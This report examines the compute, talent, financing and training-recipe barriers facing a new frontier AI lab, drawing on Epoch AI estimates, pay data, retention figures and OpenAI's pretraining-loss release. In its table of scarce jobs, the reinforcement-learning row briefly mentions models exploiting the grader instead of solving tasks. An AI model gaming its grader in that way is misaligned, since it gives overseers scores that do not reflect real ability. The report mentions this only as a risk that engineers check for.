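Epoch AI, which put OpenAI at 1.7 million H100-equivalents, estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic was probably using over 1 million at the end of 2025 and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) refined these figures in September and added the labs inside Google and Meta. The estimates count all compute for research, training and serving customers. The table compares them with Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2024.

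| Lab | End of 2025, H100-equivalents | 90% interval | End of 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 386,000 | 4.5-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 420,000 | 3.8-fold |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 209,000 | 5.7-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 248,000 | 4.0-fold |
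| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 203,000 | 3.0-fold |

Together the five labs used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, of which Epoch AI thinks roughly 16 million were running, so the five labs used a little under 40% of the working total. The other 60% or so went to smaller developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems and other uses. Much of that compute is under long-term contract, and a newcomer would have to buy out the existing users.

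The OpenAI estimate starts from the company's statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI divides that power among chip types in the proportions Nvidia had sold them, works out how many chips of each type it could run, and converts them to H100-equivalents. The result depends heavily on the mix, since 1.9 gigawatts would come to 1.3 million H100-equivalents if every chip were an H100 and 2.3 million if every chip were a GB200. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gives 1.64 million, which makes the published figure more credible. Neither estimate includes the chips Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models, which could add as much as 25%.

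The figure for Anthropic is less reliable because its main source is a competitor. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and a late surge in capacity could explain the difference, but so could an error in the memo. The lower end of the range has some independent support. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon site in Indiana, apparently built for Anthropic, had 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic also rented many chips elsewhere.

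The xAI estimate is the most certain because most of xAI's chips were at two sites that the company has described in detail. For Google DeepMind and Meta's lab, Epoch AI had to guess how much of the parent company's compute each lab could use.

### What the parent owns and what its lab can use

Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly three times as many as OpenAI used. Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million were running, because chips take months to install. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which sells capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic, and also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. The other half supports DeepMind's research and consumer products, along with search, advertising and other services. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind gets 46% of the running total, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents, with a 90%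 interval from 32% to 67%. Google, the world's largest owner of AI chips, may therefore have given DeepMind less compute than OpenAI had.

Meta owned 2.3 million H100-equivalents, of which about 1.7 million were running. The recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram are also large AI models, and they bring in revenue immediately. Early in 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, though it later made frontier AI a higher priority. Epoch AI attributes about half of the running chips to Meta's frontier AI lab, plus a small amount of rented compute, but this split is based largely on analysts' estimates. The lab would have had fewer than 600,000 of Meta's own chips if its share was 33%, and almost 1.4 million if it was 80%.

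A parent company's total compute is therefore an upper limit on what it can give its lab, and the lab often gets far less. The lab competes for chips with businesses that already make money, and the parent can change the split at any time. SpaceX, for example, now rents part of its compute to Anthropic and Google instead of leaving all of it to xAI.

### Two years behind a moving target

OpenAI's power capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more work per watt, so its computing capacity grew about 17-fold in those two years. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so the leaders were gaining share. Epoch AI expected another roughly fourfold increase at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

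If a leader's capacity grows by a factor g each year, an order that equals a share s of it on the day of signing will equal

s ÷ g^L

after a lead time of L years. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents was 5.7% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. If it arrives two years later, it will be 0.6% at threefold growth and 0.4% at fourfold growth. OpenAI itself has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. Epoch AI illustrates this with 12 gigawatts, which would mean 2.5-fold annual growth in power, before any gain from better chips.

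A newcomer does not need to match the whole fleet, because OpenAI used only about half of its compute for R&D in 2025. But the frontier advances during the wait, by 28 ECI points in two years at the recent pace. Better methods will get more out of the same chips by then, but the leaders will have those methods too. A buyer can reduce the problem by renting some capacity immediately, taking delivery in stages and contracting for newer chips in the later stages.

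The leaders may not keep up this pace. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that longer lead times would soon slow them down, when it estimated that OpenAI's compute stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. The slowdown had not come by late 2026. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending that year, and Anthropic's has been growing fourfold annually. The world's total compute sets a firmer limit further off. If the two companies together start with 20% of it and quadruple their compute each year while the total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that they can grow only about as fast as the chip industry.

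### Money or supply

Whether finance or supply is the tighter limit depends on the buyer. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that finance will not hold back the leading AI companies soon, and uses Anthropic as its test case. Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion when it announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025. Lenders have since committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips and about $15.2 billion for five data centres to house them.

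A separate company, not Anthropic, borrowed this money. It buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the debt. Broadcom, which supplies the chip systems, has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of that $30 billion carries 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise carries 8.5%, partly because its lenders are also repaid last. Google gives similar support for the rent on the data centres.

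This is good evidence about a lab with very fast revenue growth and suppliers willing to guarantee its debts, but much weaker evidence about a newcomer, which may have neither. At a panel in May with executives from three cloud companies, The Information described capital as the main bottleneck. Credit has since become harder to get for some borrowers. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*, report that the cloud company CoreWeave pays about 7% on most of its existing debt, which is backed by contracts with creditworthy customers, but that investors now want 15% to 16% on its ordinary bonds. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, expects rising borrowing costs and political resistance to new data centres to make AI more expensive to provide.

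Suppliers have an interest in filling this gap. Nvidia has offered guarantees of up to $118 billion for its cloud customers, according to CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. It also mentions a fear that more chips will be made than data centres can house. Buyers could then get chips more easily but would still have to wait for somewhere to run them. Alderson, a software developer who writes about the industry, attributes most data-centre delays to shortages of power, chips, memory and construction workers, which money alone cannot quickly fix.

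Meta's experience supports this view for companies that are already rich. In late 2025 it signed a $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave that runs to the end of 2031, an average of about $2.3 billion a year. Epoch AI infers from CoreWeave's accounts that in early 2026 Meta was spending on this capacity at an annual rate of at most $800 million. This suggests that months after signing, Meta had at best about a third of the compute it had contracted for.

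## Recruiting and keeping people who can run a frontier training

A company waiting for chips can use the time to hire, and may need all of that time. Most people with experience of frontier training already work for a leading lab. Some would also have to serve garden leave, a paid period in which a departing employee may not work for a competitor. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects garden leave of 6 to 12 months to delay many senior researchers' moves to new labs.

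### The scarce jobs

| Job | Main work | Why the experience is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining research | Choosing the model's size and design, the amount of data and the settings that control how fast the parameters change | Some choices that work in small models fail in large ones |
| Large-scale systems engineering | Splitting the model across thousands of chips, keeping data moving between them and restarting after faults | Faults that are rare on a hundred chips are routine on 100,000 |
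| Reinforcement learning | Building tasks and graders, and checking that the model solves the tasks instead of exploiting the grader | It takes a strong pretrained model and a lot of compute to practise on |
| Data | Collecting, filtering and mixing text, generating synthetic data and keeping test questions out | The effect of a choice shows only after a model has trained on the data |
| Leading the run | Deciding which changes go in, and whether to continue, go back or stop when results look wrong | Each large run has only a few such positions |

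How well one of these jobs is done can alone determine whether a run is affordable. In the worked example, good systems engineers save $525 million by keeping utilisation at 40% instead of 10%.

A few people have experience in most of the jobs involved in training a model. By 2024, Liu Yu, a former research director at the Chinese company SenseTime, had taken a model from data processing to finished product, training it on more than 4,000 chips. Even experience with a thousand chips was scarce then, according to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article by the Chinese news outlet 36Kr. So many investors approached Liu about his start-up that he refused to see most of them.

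### How many people have done this work

Estimates of how many people can build frontier AI systems at scale usually come to a few hundred. *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes* (Mealha, 2026) gives that number, and The Blaze quotes the entrepreneur Naveen Rao's estimate of a couple of hundred worldwide. Neither source explains how the people were counted. A headhunter told 36Kr that 200 people in China alone could lead a large pretraining effort, which conflicts with Rao's estimate if both describe the same group. In 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, drew up a list of a few hundred core researchers to recruit, but the list did not attempt to count everyone with these skills.

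Staff data give an upper limit on the number of people who can run a frontier training. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the data company Zeki analysed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Many of them have probably never worked on a frontier run. But Zeki left out managers, so it may have missed some people who lead these runs.

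Contrary Research reports that Anthropic grew from about 300 employees to 950 in less than a year before November 2024. It released Claude 3 Opus, one of the best models of its time, in March 2024, so a company of a few hundred people, including lawyers and sales staff, could reach the frontier. If about ten labs have each had a core team of 50 to 200, then 500 to 2,000 people have worked on frontier training. This is a rough guess, because the labs do not publish the sizes of these teams.

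Author lists could give a more direct count, but they mix central and minor contributors and soon go out of date. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 people listed on the paper for AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, had left the company.

### Ordinary pay

The firmest figure comes from the documents for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. The company spent $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (DoNews, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same filing, puts the stock portion at $1.1 billion. Dividing by the headcount in *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives an average cost of about $1.3 million per employee at an annual rate, of which about $830,000 was stock and $450,000 was salary, bonus,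 benefits and payroll tax. The average covers every department, and the stock figure is an accounting value, so a researcher's actual pay may be very different.

The other figures for ordinary staff are less certain. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates junior pay at three labs, while 36Kr relies on interviews with recruiters and researchers. The estimate for senior staff at DeepMind comes from IT168's *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (2026). This Chinese article repeats foreign press reports and warns that some circulating figures are inflated. The table converts yuan at seven to the dollar.

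| Group | Annual pay | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic | about $350,000 | April 2026 |
| Junior researchers at DeepSeek | $100,000 to $200,000 | April 2026 |
| Ordinary model researchers at Chinese companies | $290,000 to $430,000 | 2026 |
| Top new graduates at the largest Chinese companies | $700,000 or more | 2026 |
| Senior researchers at Google DeepMind | $500,000 to $2 million | August 2026 |

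Epoch AI concludes that junior pay at the American labs is about twice DeepSeek's, even after adjusting for purchasing power. But its dollar figures for DeepSeek appear to use the market exchange rate, and accounting for lower Chinese prices would narrow the gap. Pay in China is rising quickly. One researcher told 36Kr that an ordinary colleague would now expect at least 2 million yuan, up from 1 million a year earlier. Each large company has perhaps 10 to 20 people earning more than 10 million yuan ($1.4 million), and a handful earn 100 million.

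### The very large offers

In the summer of 2025, Meta started a bidding contest by recruiting for its new Superintelligence Labs. EMARKETER, a market research firm, cites *Wired*'s reporting of pay packages worth up to $300 million over four years and signing bonuses of $100 million. According to Huxiu's *AI人才天价薪酬背后* (2026), a Chinese commentary, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that Meta was making offers, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann said they were real. Meta's spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of pay. The reports of very large packages are therefore well supported, but the claim of a $100 million signing bonus is not.

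The largest reported sum is Meta's offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, of a package that could have reached $1.5 billion with top bonuses and strong stock performance. 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese report based on the *Wall Street Journal*, states that Tulloch turned it down and joined Meta some months later for an undisclosed amount. Kabir says Meta recruited someone with a package worth over $1 billion, which seems to conflate the refused offer with the later hire.

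Stock sales are better evidence of how much money has reached employees. Huxiu reports that more than 600 OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock in October 2025, an average of nearly $11 million each, and that 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million. To hire such people, a newcomer has to compensate them for the stock they would leave behind, and its own shares are riskier.

These prices make more sense when compared with compute budgets. A researcher who makes a $5 billion research programme 2% more efficient saves $100 million. Staff have also become a smaller share of total costs. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (January 2025) put labour at 29% to 49% of frontier labs' costs. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff and nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure. Even if only 60% of that $10 billion went on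 R&D, staff would make up about 22% of combined spending on staff and R&D compute.

### Why higher pay does not quickly create more experts

People learn to run frontier training mainly by doing it, and few employers can afford the runs. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected only about ten notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026. Anthropic's disclosure shows that smaller runs can also provide useful experience. But at the prices used earlier, even a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $17.5 million, not counting experiments, which is more than most universities can afford. Even at labs that can pay, only a few people make the main decisions.

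High pay mostly moves experienced people from one lab to another, though labs also add to the supply by training newcomers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2024 that the company hired senior people from top firms and theoretical physicists who learn fast, according to Contrary Research. Training newcomers works for a lab that has experienced staff to teach them and large runs for them to practise on, but a new company starts without either.

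Candidates also compare how much compute they would have at each lab. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) lists access to computing power, influence over what the lab builds and freedom to choose a technical approach among the things top researchers care about. Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is about 220 for each of the 5,300 employees it had nine months later, and the actual ratio was higher because the company was smaller at the end of 2025. A newcomer with 100,000 H100s could provide 220 per employee for up to about 450 employees, and without customers it could use nearly all of the chips for research. But it would have to stay small, and a researcher who wants to test an idea on a very large run needs a large cluster, however many chips there are per employee.

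Colleagues and reputation also matter. According to 36Kr, many young Chinese researchers think working on the core training of a leading model would help their careers more than a higher salary now. This favours labs that already have a leading model. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Meta's weak record in generative AI made some candidates hesitate despite the money it offered.

A newcomer can offer seniority instead. Headhunters for Chinese companies tell OpenAI researchers that they could run a whole team in China rather than be one of several hundred researchers at OpenAI. Tencent has recruited well-known researchers from Silicon Valley this way.

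### Luke Metz's three moves

Luke Metz left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Thinking Machines, the start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. In January 2026 he returned to OpenAI with two other members of the founding team, Barret Zoph and Sam Schoenholz. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reported that he joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs in late August. Zoph left OpenAI for Google the same month.

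OpenAI kept Metz for about seven months the second time. A data centre takes one to two years to build, so a newcomer that hired someone like Metz when construction began could lose that person before the building opened.

Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, look at why people left Thinking Machines. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the start-up's staff said they left mostly for money and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The researcher also mentioned frustration over unclear product plans, although these problems had since eased. Kahn and Goldman add that new labs may struggle to get enough chips. The evidence for each reason is thin, and none of it concerns Metz. The departures do show that raising about $2 billion was not enough to keep the founding team together. Tulloch had already left for Meta,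 and in July 2026 Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year.

Meta, which gained from these moves, soon lost people too. In September 2026, Albergotti reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch was leaving after about a year. He had delayed his departure until Meta launched its new models and assistant.

Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for a licence from the start-up Character.AI, in a deal that also brought back Noam Shazeer, who became a co-lead of its Gemini models. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that he left for OpenAI in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Google had given leading researchers stock they could sell sooner, to stop rivals from luring them away. It also suggests that the expected stock-market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic offered even larger gains.

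### Retention by lab

Zeki compares how many research and engineering staff each lab hires with how many leave.

| Lab | Hires per departure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | about 2, down from about 12 in mid-2023 | third quarter of 2026 |

A fast-growing lab scores well on this measure even if many people leave, because it hires so many. The growth rate allows a rough correction:

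departures as a share of starting staff = annual growth ÷ (hires per departure − 1)

Zeki puts average annual growth since 2022 at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. With these rates, the formula gives yearly departures of about 7% at Anthropic (1.52 ÷ 21) and 21% at OpenAI (0.97 ÷ 4.7). These figures are approximate because the growth rates are averages over several years, but Anthropic's faster growth alone can't explain an advantage this large.

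The venture capital firm SignalFire found that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI, according to IT168. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Fortune (2025) attributed some of Anthropic's earlier appeal to flexible work, its commitment to safety and Claude's popularity with developers. Nolan's interviews suggest that people left DeepMind because of low morale, resentment at having to build products and the pay at rival labs.

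The figures for Meta conflict. People in AI, a firm that analyses LinkedIn profiles, counted 778 research scientists joining Meta and 785 leaving in the year to August 2026, according to Huxiu. That is about one hire per departure, whereas Zeki found three. Meta's retention may have got worse in 2026, but the firms also count different jobs, and people do not always update their profiles. Both firms put Meta well behind Anthropic.

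*People in AI* also found that the median researcher at Anthropic had been there for 0.8 years. This is mostly because the research staff grew by about 150% in a year. Even if nobody had left, about 60% of them would have been there for less than a year.

### Whether the shortage is of people or of organisation

Some of the industry's leaders think that a good organisation is harder to find than good individuals. When Meta was recruiting OpenAI's staff in 2025, Altman replied that OpenAI's culture was good at repeatable innovation. Amodei said that "talent density beats talent mass", and he slowed hiring to maintain quality. Both men had an interest in persuading their employees to stay, but other evidence also supports the view.

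Kahn and Goldman note that DeepSeek and Moonshot built competitive models without recruiting from the same pool as the American labs. Google lost Shazeer in June 2026 and its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, in August, yet in October it released Gemini 4 Argon, about six weeks behind the frontier. That suggests an established lab can lose famous people and stay close to the frontier, though it may be too early to tell, because much of the work on that model probably predates the departures.

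ByteDance's experience supports both sides, because the company needed better leadership and got it by hiring one of the few people who had already done the job. The first head of its model team, Seed, was an experienced engineer from search and recommendation who had never built a large language model. ByteDance replaced him in 2025 with Wu Yonghui, who had worked on Gemini at Google, and industry opinion now favours the change. 36Kr also credits Zhou Chang, whom ByteDance hired from Alibaba in 2024, with helping it advance quickly in models that handle images and video.

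Organisation also determines how much damage a departure does. Parekh argues that companies that keep their people build on what they know, while the others pay to start again about every eighteen months. ByteDance lost nearly 70 key technical staff from Seed in a single year, and 36Kr suggests that this may have prompted it to improve pay and stock. According to an employee, the company also goes to the expense of keeping two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, so that one can take over if a competitor hires the other.

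A newcomer's most useful hire may therefore be a group that has already worked together. Anthropic, for example, began with a group of former OpenAI employees. But Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* warns that even star founders cannot compete at the frontier without very large amounts of compute and investors willing to accept years of losses.

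## Choosing the training recipe: what published papers leave out

Once a lab has chips and staff, it has to choose a training recipe, which is the full set of decisions about how to train the model. These include settings for the optimiser, the procedure that uses the model's errors to adjust its parameters.

| Part of the recipe | What the lab decides | What papers on open-weight models usually give |
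|---|---|---|
| Architecture | How many layers the model has, how many parameters each token uses, how the model compares a token with earlier ones | Nearly everything, because the released weights reveal it |
| Data mixture | Which text to include, how to filter it, how much of it is code or mathematics, how often to repeat it | Totals and broad categories, seldom the documents or the filters |
| Optimiser settings | How far to shift the parameters after each batch, how large the batches are | The main values |
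| Schedule of stages | When to make smaller shifts, when to bring in better data or longer texts, when to start RL | An outline |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose almost none of the training recipe for their leading models. Even the most detailed papers from other developers mainly describe the choices that worked and rarely report how many alternatives failed. A newcomer that copies a published recipe gets settings that suited one model size, one dataset and one cluster. If it changes any of these, it has to test the recipe again.

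### Testing on small models and extrapolating

A lab tests its ideas on a series of small models, each trained with several times the compute of the one before. It measures each model's loss on held-out text, which is text kept out of the training data. OpenAI uses its own internal code as held-out text because its staff, quoted in *GPT 4.5*, know that the code is not public. The losses usually lie close to a smooth curve, called a scaling law, which the lab extends to the size of the planned run. The lab then trains the same series with one change to the recipe and compares the two curves at that size.

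The following numbers are invented to show how this can go wrong. Suppose that the loss depends on the training compute C, in FLOP, as follows:

old method: loss = 1.50 × (C / 10^20)^−0.050

new method: loss = 1.52 × (C / 10^20)^−0.055

The new method starts slightly worse but improves faster as compute grows. The last column shows how much compute the old method needs to reach the new method's loss, as a multiple of what the new method uses. Costs use the prices from the earlier worked example.

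| Training compute | Cost of one run | Loss, old method | Loss, new method | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | $175 | 1.500 | 1.520 | 0.8-fold (a loss) |
| 10^22 FLOP | $17,500 | 1.191 | 1.180 | 1.2-fold |
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.75 million | 0.946 | 0.916 | 1.9-fold |
| 10^26 FLOP | $175 million | 0.752 | 0.711 | 3.1-fold |

A lab that tested training methods only at 10^20 FLOP would reject one that cuts the cost of its final run by two-thirds. Researchers call such methods scale-dependent because their benefit varies with the amount of compute used.

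Testing at several sizes helps, but small errors grow when the lab extends the curve. Suppose it measures the old method's loss correctly at 10^20 FLOP but gets a value 1% too high at 10^22 because of the parameters' random starting values. The error grows to 3% at 10^26, and on these curves a 3% difference in loss corresponds to a 1.8-fold difference in compute. The true difference between the two methods at 10^22 is only 1%, so the lab could easily pick the wrong one. The lab can reduce this risk by repeating the runs with other starting values or adding a larger test at 10^24 FLOP.

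The benefit of a real method can depend much more strongly on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as described by Epoch AI, compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. At 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach the same loss, and at 3 × 10^16 FLOP it needed 26 times as much. Extending the curves to 10^23 FLOP and including a few other improvements gives a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold, but this figure is very uncertain because the largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP.

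Extrapolation from small models once misled most of the field. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) advised labs to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found that model size and data should grow about equally. Its model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, beat the older Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, although both took 5 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP (estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake lasted two years because it did little harm until models became very large and because finding it took many expensive runs.

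Other gains shrink with scale. Patel and Han (2026) point out in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that carefully filtering a small model's data helps a lot because the model has little capacity. A large model can also learn from lower-quality text, and strict filtering may leave it with too little training data.

### How fast recipes improve

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a training recipe needs to reach a given capability, so it doubles when a new recipe needs half as much. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency grows about tenfold a year across all stages of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Published estimates for pretraining alone range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. In 2025, Amodei guessed about fourfold a year.

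The estimates differ so much partly because labs rarely disclose training compute, and partly because the estimates cover different things. Patel and Han ran an experiment to separate two of the components. They took a public model design and a public body of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained different combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model designs had cut it 3.7-fold. Multiplying the two gives a reduction of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

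This is far below tenfold, but it leaves out RL, unpublished methods and anything that helps only in large models. Patel and Han add that much research on model design is meant to prevent failures rather than save compute. These failures, such as running out of memory or uncontrollably large parameter updates, appear only as models and clusters grow. A newcomer that ranked published methods by how much compute they save in small tests would undervalue the ones it needs most in the final run.

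*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is more sceptical. It puts all improvements to the core algorithm since 2018, apart from a well-tuned Transformer, at less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. It also suggests that labs count some work twice. For example, a lab adds chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. Counting that as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency is misleading if the extra chips already count as growth in compute. The estimate is rough, and the author has never trained a language model. But newcomers also have to do the kind of work in the example, even though efficiency statistics shouldn't include it.

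A newcomer with a smaller cluster could copy every method exactly and still benefit less than the lab that invented them, if some of the gain depends on using more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that labs usually measure gains by estimating how much compute the old recipe would need to match the newer model, and illustrates this with made-up numbers. Suppose a lab trains one model in 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and another in 2026 with 3 × 10^25. Matching the newer model with the 2025 recipe would take 10^26 FLOP, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. If the lab used the 2026 recipe with only 10^25 FLOP, matching the result with the 2025 recipe would take 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5-fold. The rest of the gain is available only to a lab that also increases its compute.

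Published growth rates also describe the field as a whole. Epoch AI acknowledges that one of the earlier estimates assumed, falsely, that every lab had equally good methods at any given date. So a newcomer can't count on its recipe improving tenfold a year just because the leaders' recipes do.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), released data on the company's pretraining progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the pretraining loss. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, averaged over the test text. If a model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 20%, the negative logarithms are 0.69 and 1.61, and the loss is their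 average, 1.15.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, covering 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out part of OpenAI's code. They fitted two straight lines to the loss over time, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This means that the geometric average of the probabilities the models gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the break and at a rate of 17% a year after it.

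The factor of seven is less certain than the change itself. METR gives a range of four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The steeper line is also based on less than a year of data. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's test set is small and also raises a doubt about the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokeniser with GPT-4o, and changing the tokens can change an average calculated per token. But that happened in 2024, so it cannot easily explain a break in the trend in 2026.

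Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR attributes part of this difference to the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. The companies use different test texts, so their losses are not directly comparable.

OpenAI's flat period in pretraining may be the most useful part of the record for a newcomer. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they were released almost three years apart. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. OpenAI's president, Brockman, had described the base model from that time, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming together. If this explanation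 is right, even a lab with experienced staff, working code and more compute than almost anyone else can make little pretraining progress for two years.

The data do not show whether the losses fell mainly because of better recipes or more compute. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which OpenAI has not published. A lower loss at the same compute would be evidence of a better recipe, but a much larger run might lower the loss without any new ideas.

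A separate puzzle is why ECI and METR's own capability index show no break in early 2026. In a research note of 5 December, METR staff suggest that models also differ in how well they use the text they generate, for example when reasoning at length before answering. Improving that ability can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) says this happened between GPT-4o and o3. Capability could then have risen steadily while the main source of the gains changed. METR presents this as a hypothesis and has reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

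Pachocki acknowledged that the release shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. A competitor could try to measure its own progress in the same way, but it could not tell from the losses alone what data, architecture or settings produced them.

### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how laboratories copied the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser. No laboratory he studied succeeded using published articles alone. All those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had a working laser, though contact did not guarantee success. Builders did not always know which details mattered. For example, some of the wires had to be short, and a builder could get this right without knowing it mattered, by copying the layout of a working laser.

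MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, made a similar argument about bombs. They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who said that calculations could not replace judgement and that newcomers needed years of work beside experienced colleagues to develop it. If testing stopped and the designers retired without training successors, the skill could disappear even though the documents survived. The early Soviet bomb programme offers some support. Its scientists received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945 but did not test their own copy until 1949. They also had to produce the plutonium, however, so the four-year delay cannot be attributed to a lack of tacit knowledge alone. Similarly, the time an AI lab spends waiting for chips should not be counted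 as evidence that its training recipe is difficult.

AI differs from both cases because a lab can copy code exactly. Someone has to build each laser by hand, but a training program runs the same way on the same chips anywhere. A lab that had another lab's complete code, data and settings could probably repeat that lab's run with few people. In OpenAI's recorded discussion *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* (April 2025), Altman asked how small a team from the company could now retrain GPT-4. Alex Paino, who had led machine learning for GPT-4.5's pretraining, answered five to ten people, whereas GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds.

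Paino's answer is good evidence that labs turn much of their early experience into code and tools. It is weaker evidence that a newcomer could repeat the result with ten people, because Paino was talking about OpenAI's own staff using OpenAI's systems to repeat a two-year-old result. Those five to ten people would presumably be among the staff who know the most, and a newcomer would have neither them nor the code.

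Code also leaves out some of what its developers know. A configuration file shows the value chosen for a setting, but not which other values failed or whether the chosen one will still work in a model ten times as large. Code that runs well on one cluster may need months of changes to run well on another with different chips or a different network. Tacit knowledge therefore probably matters much more for designing the next run than for repeating an old one on the same equipment.

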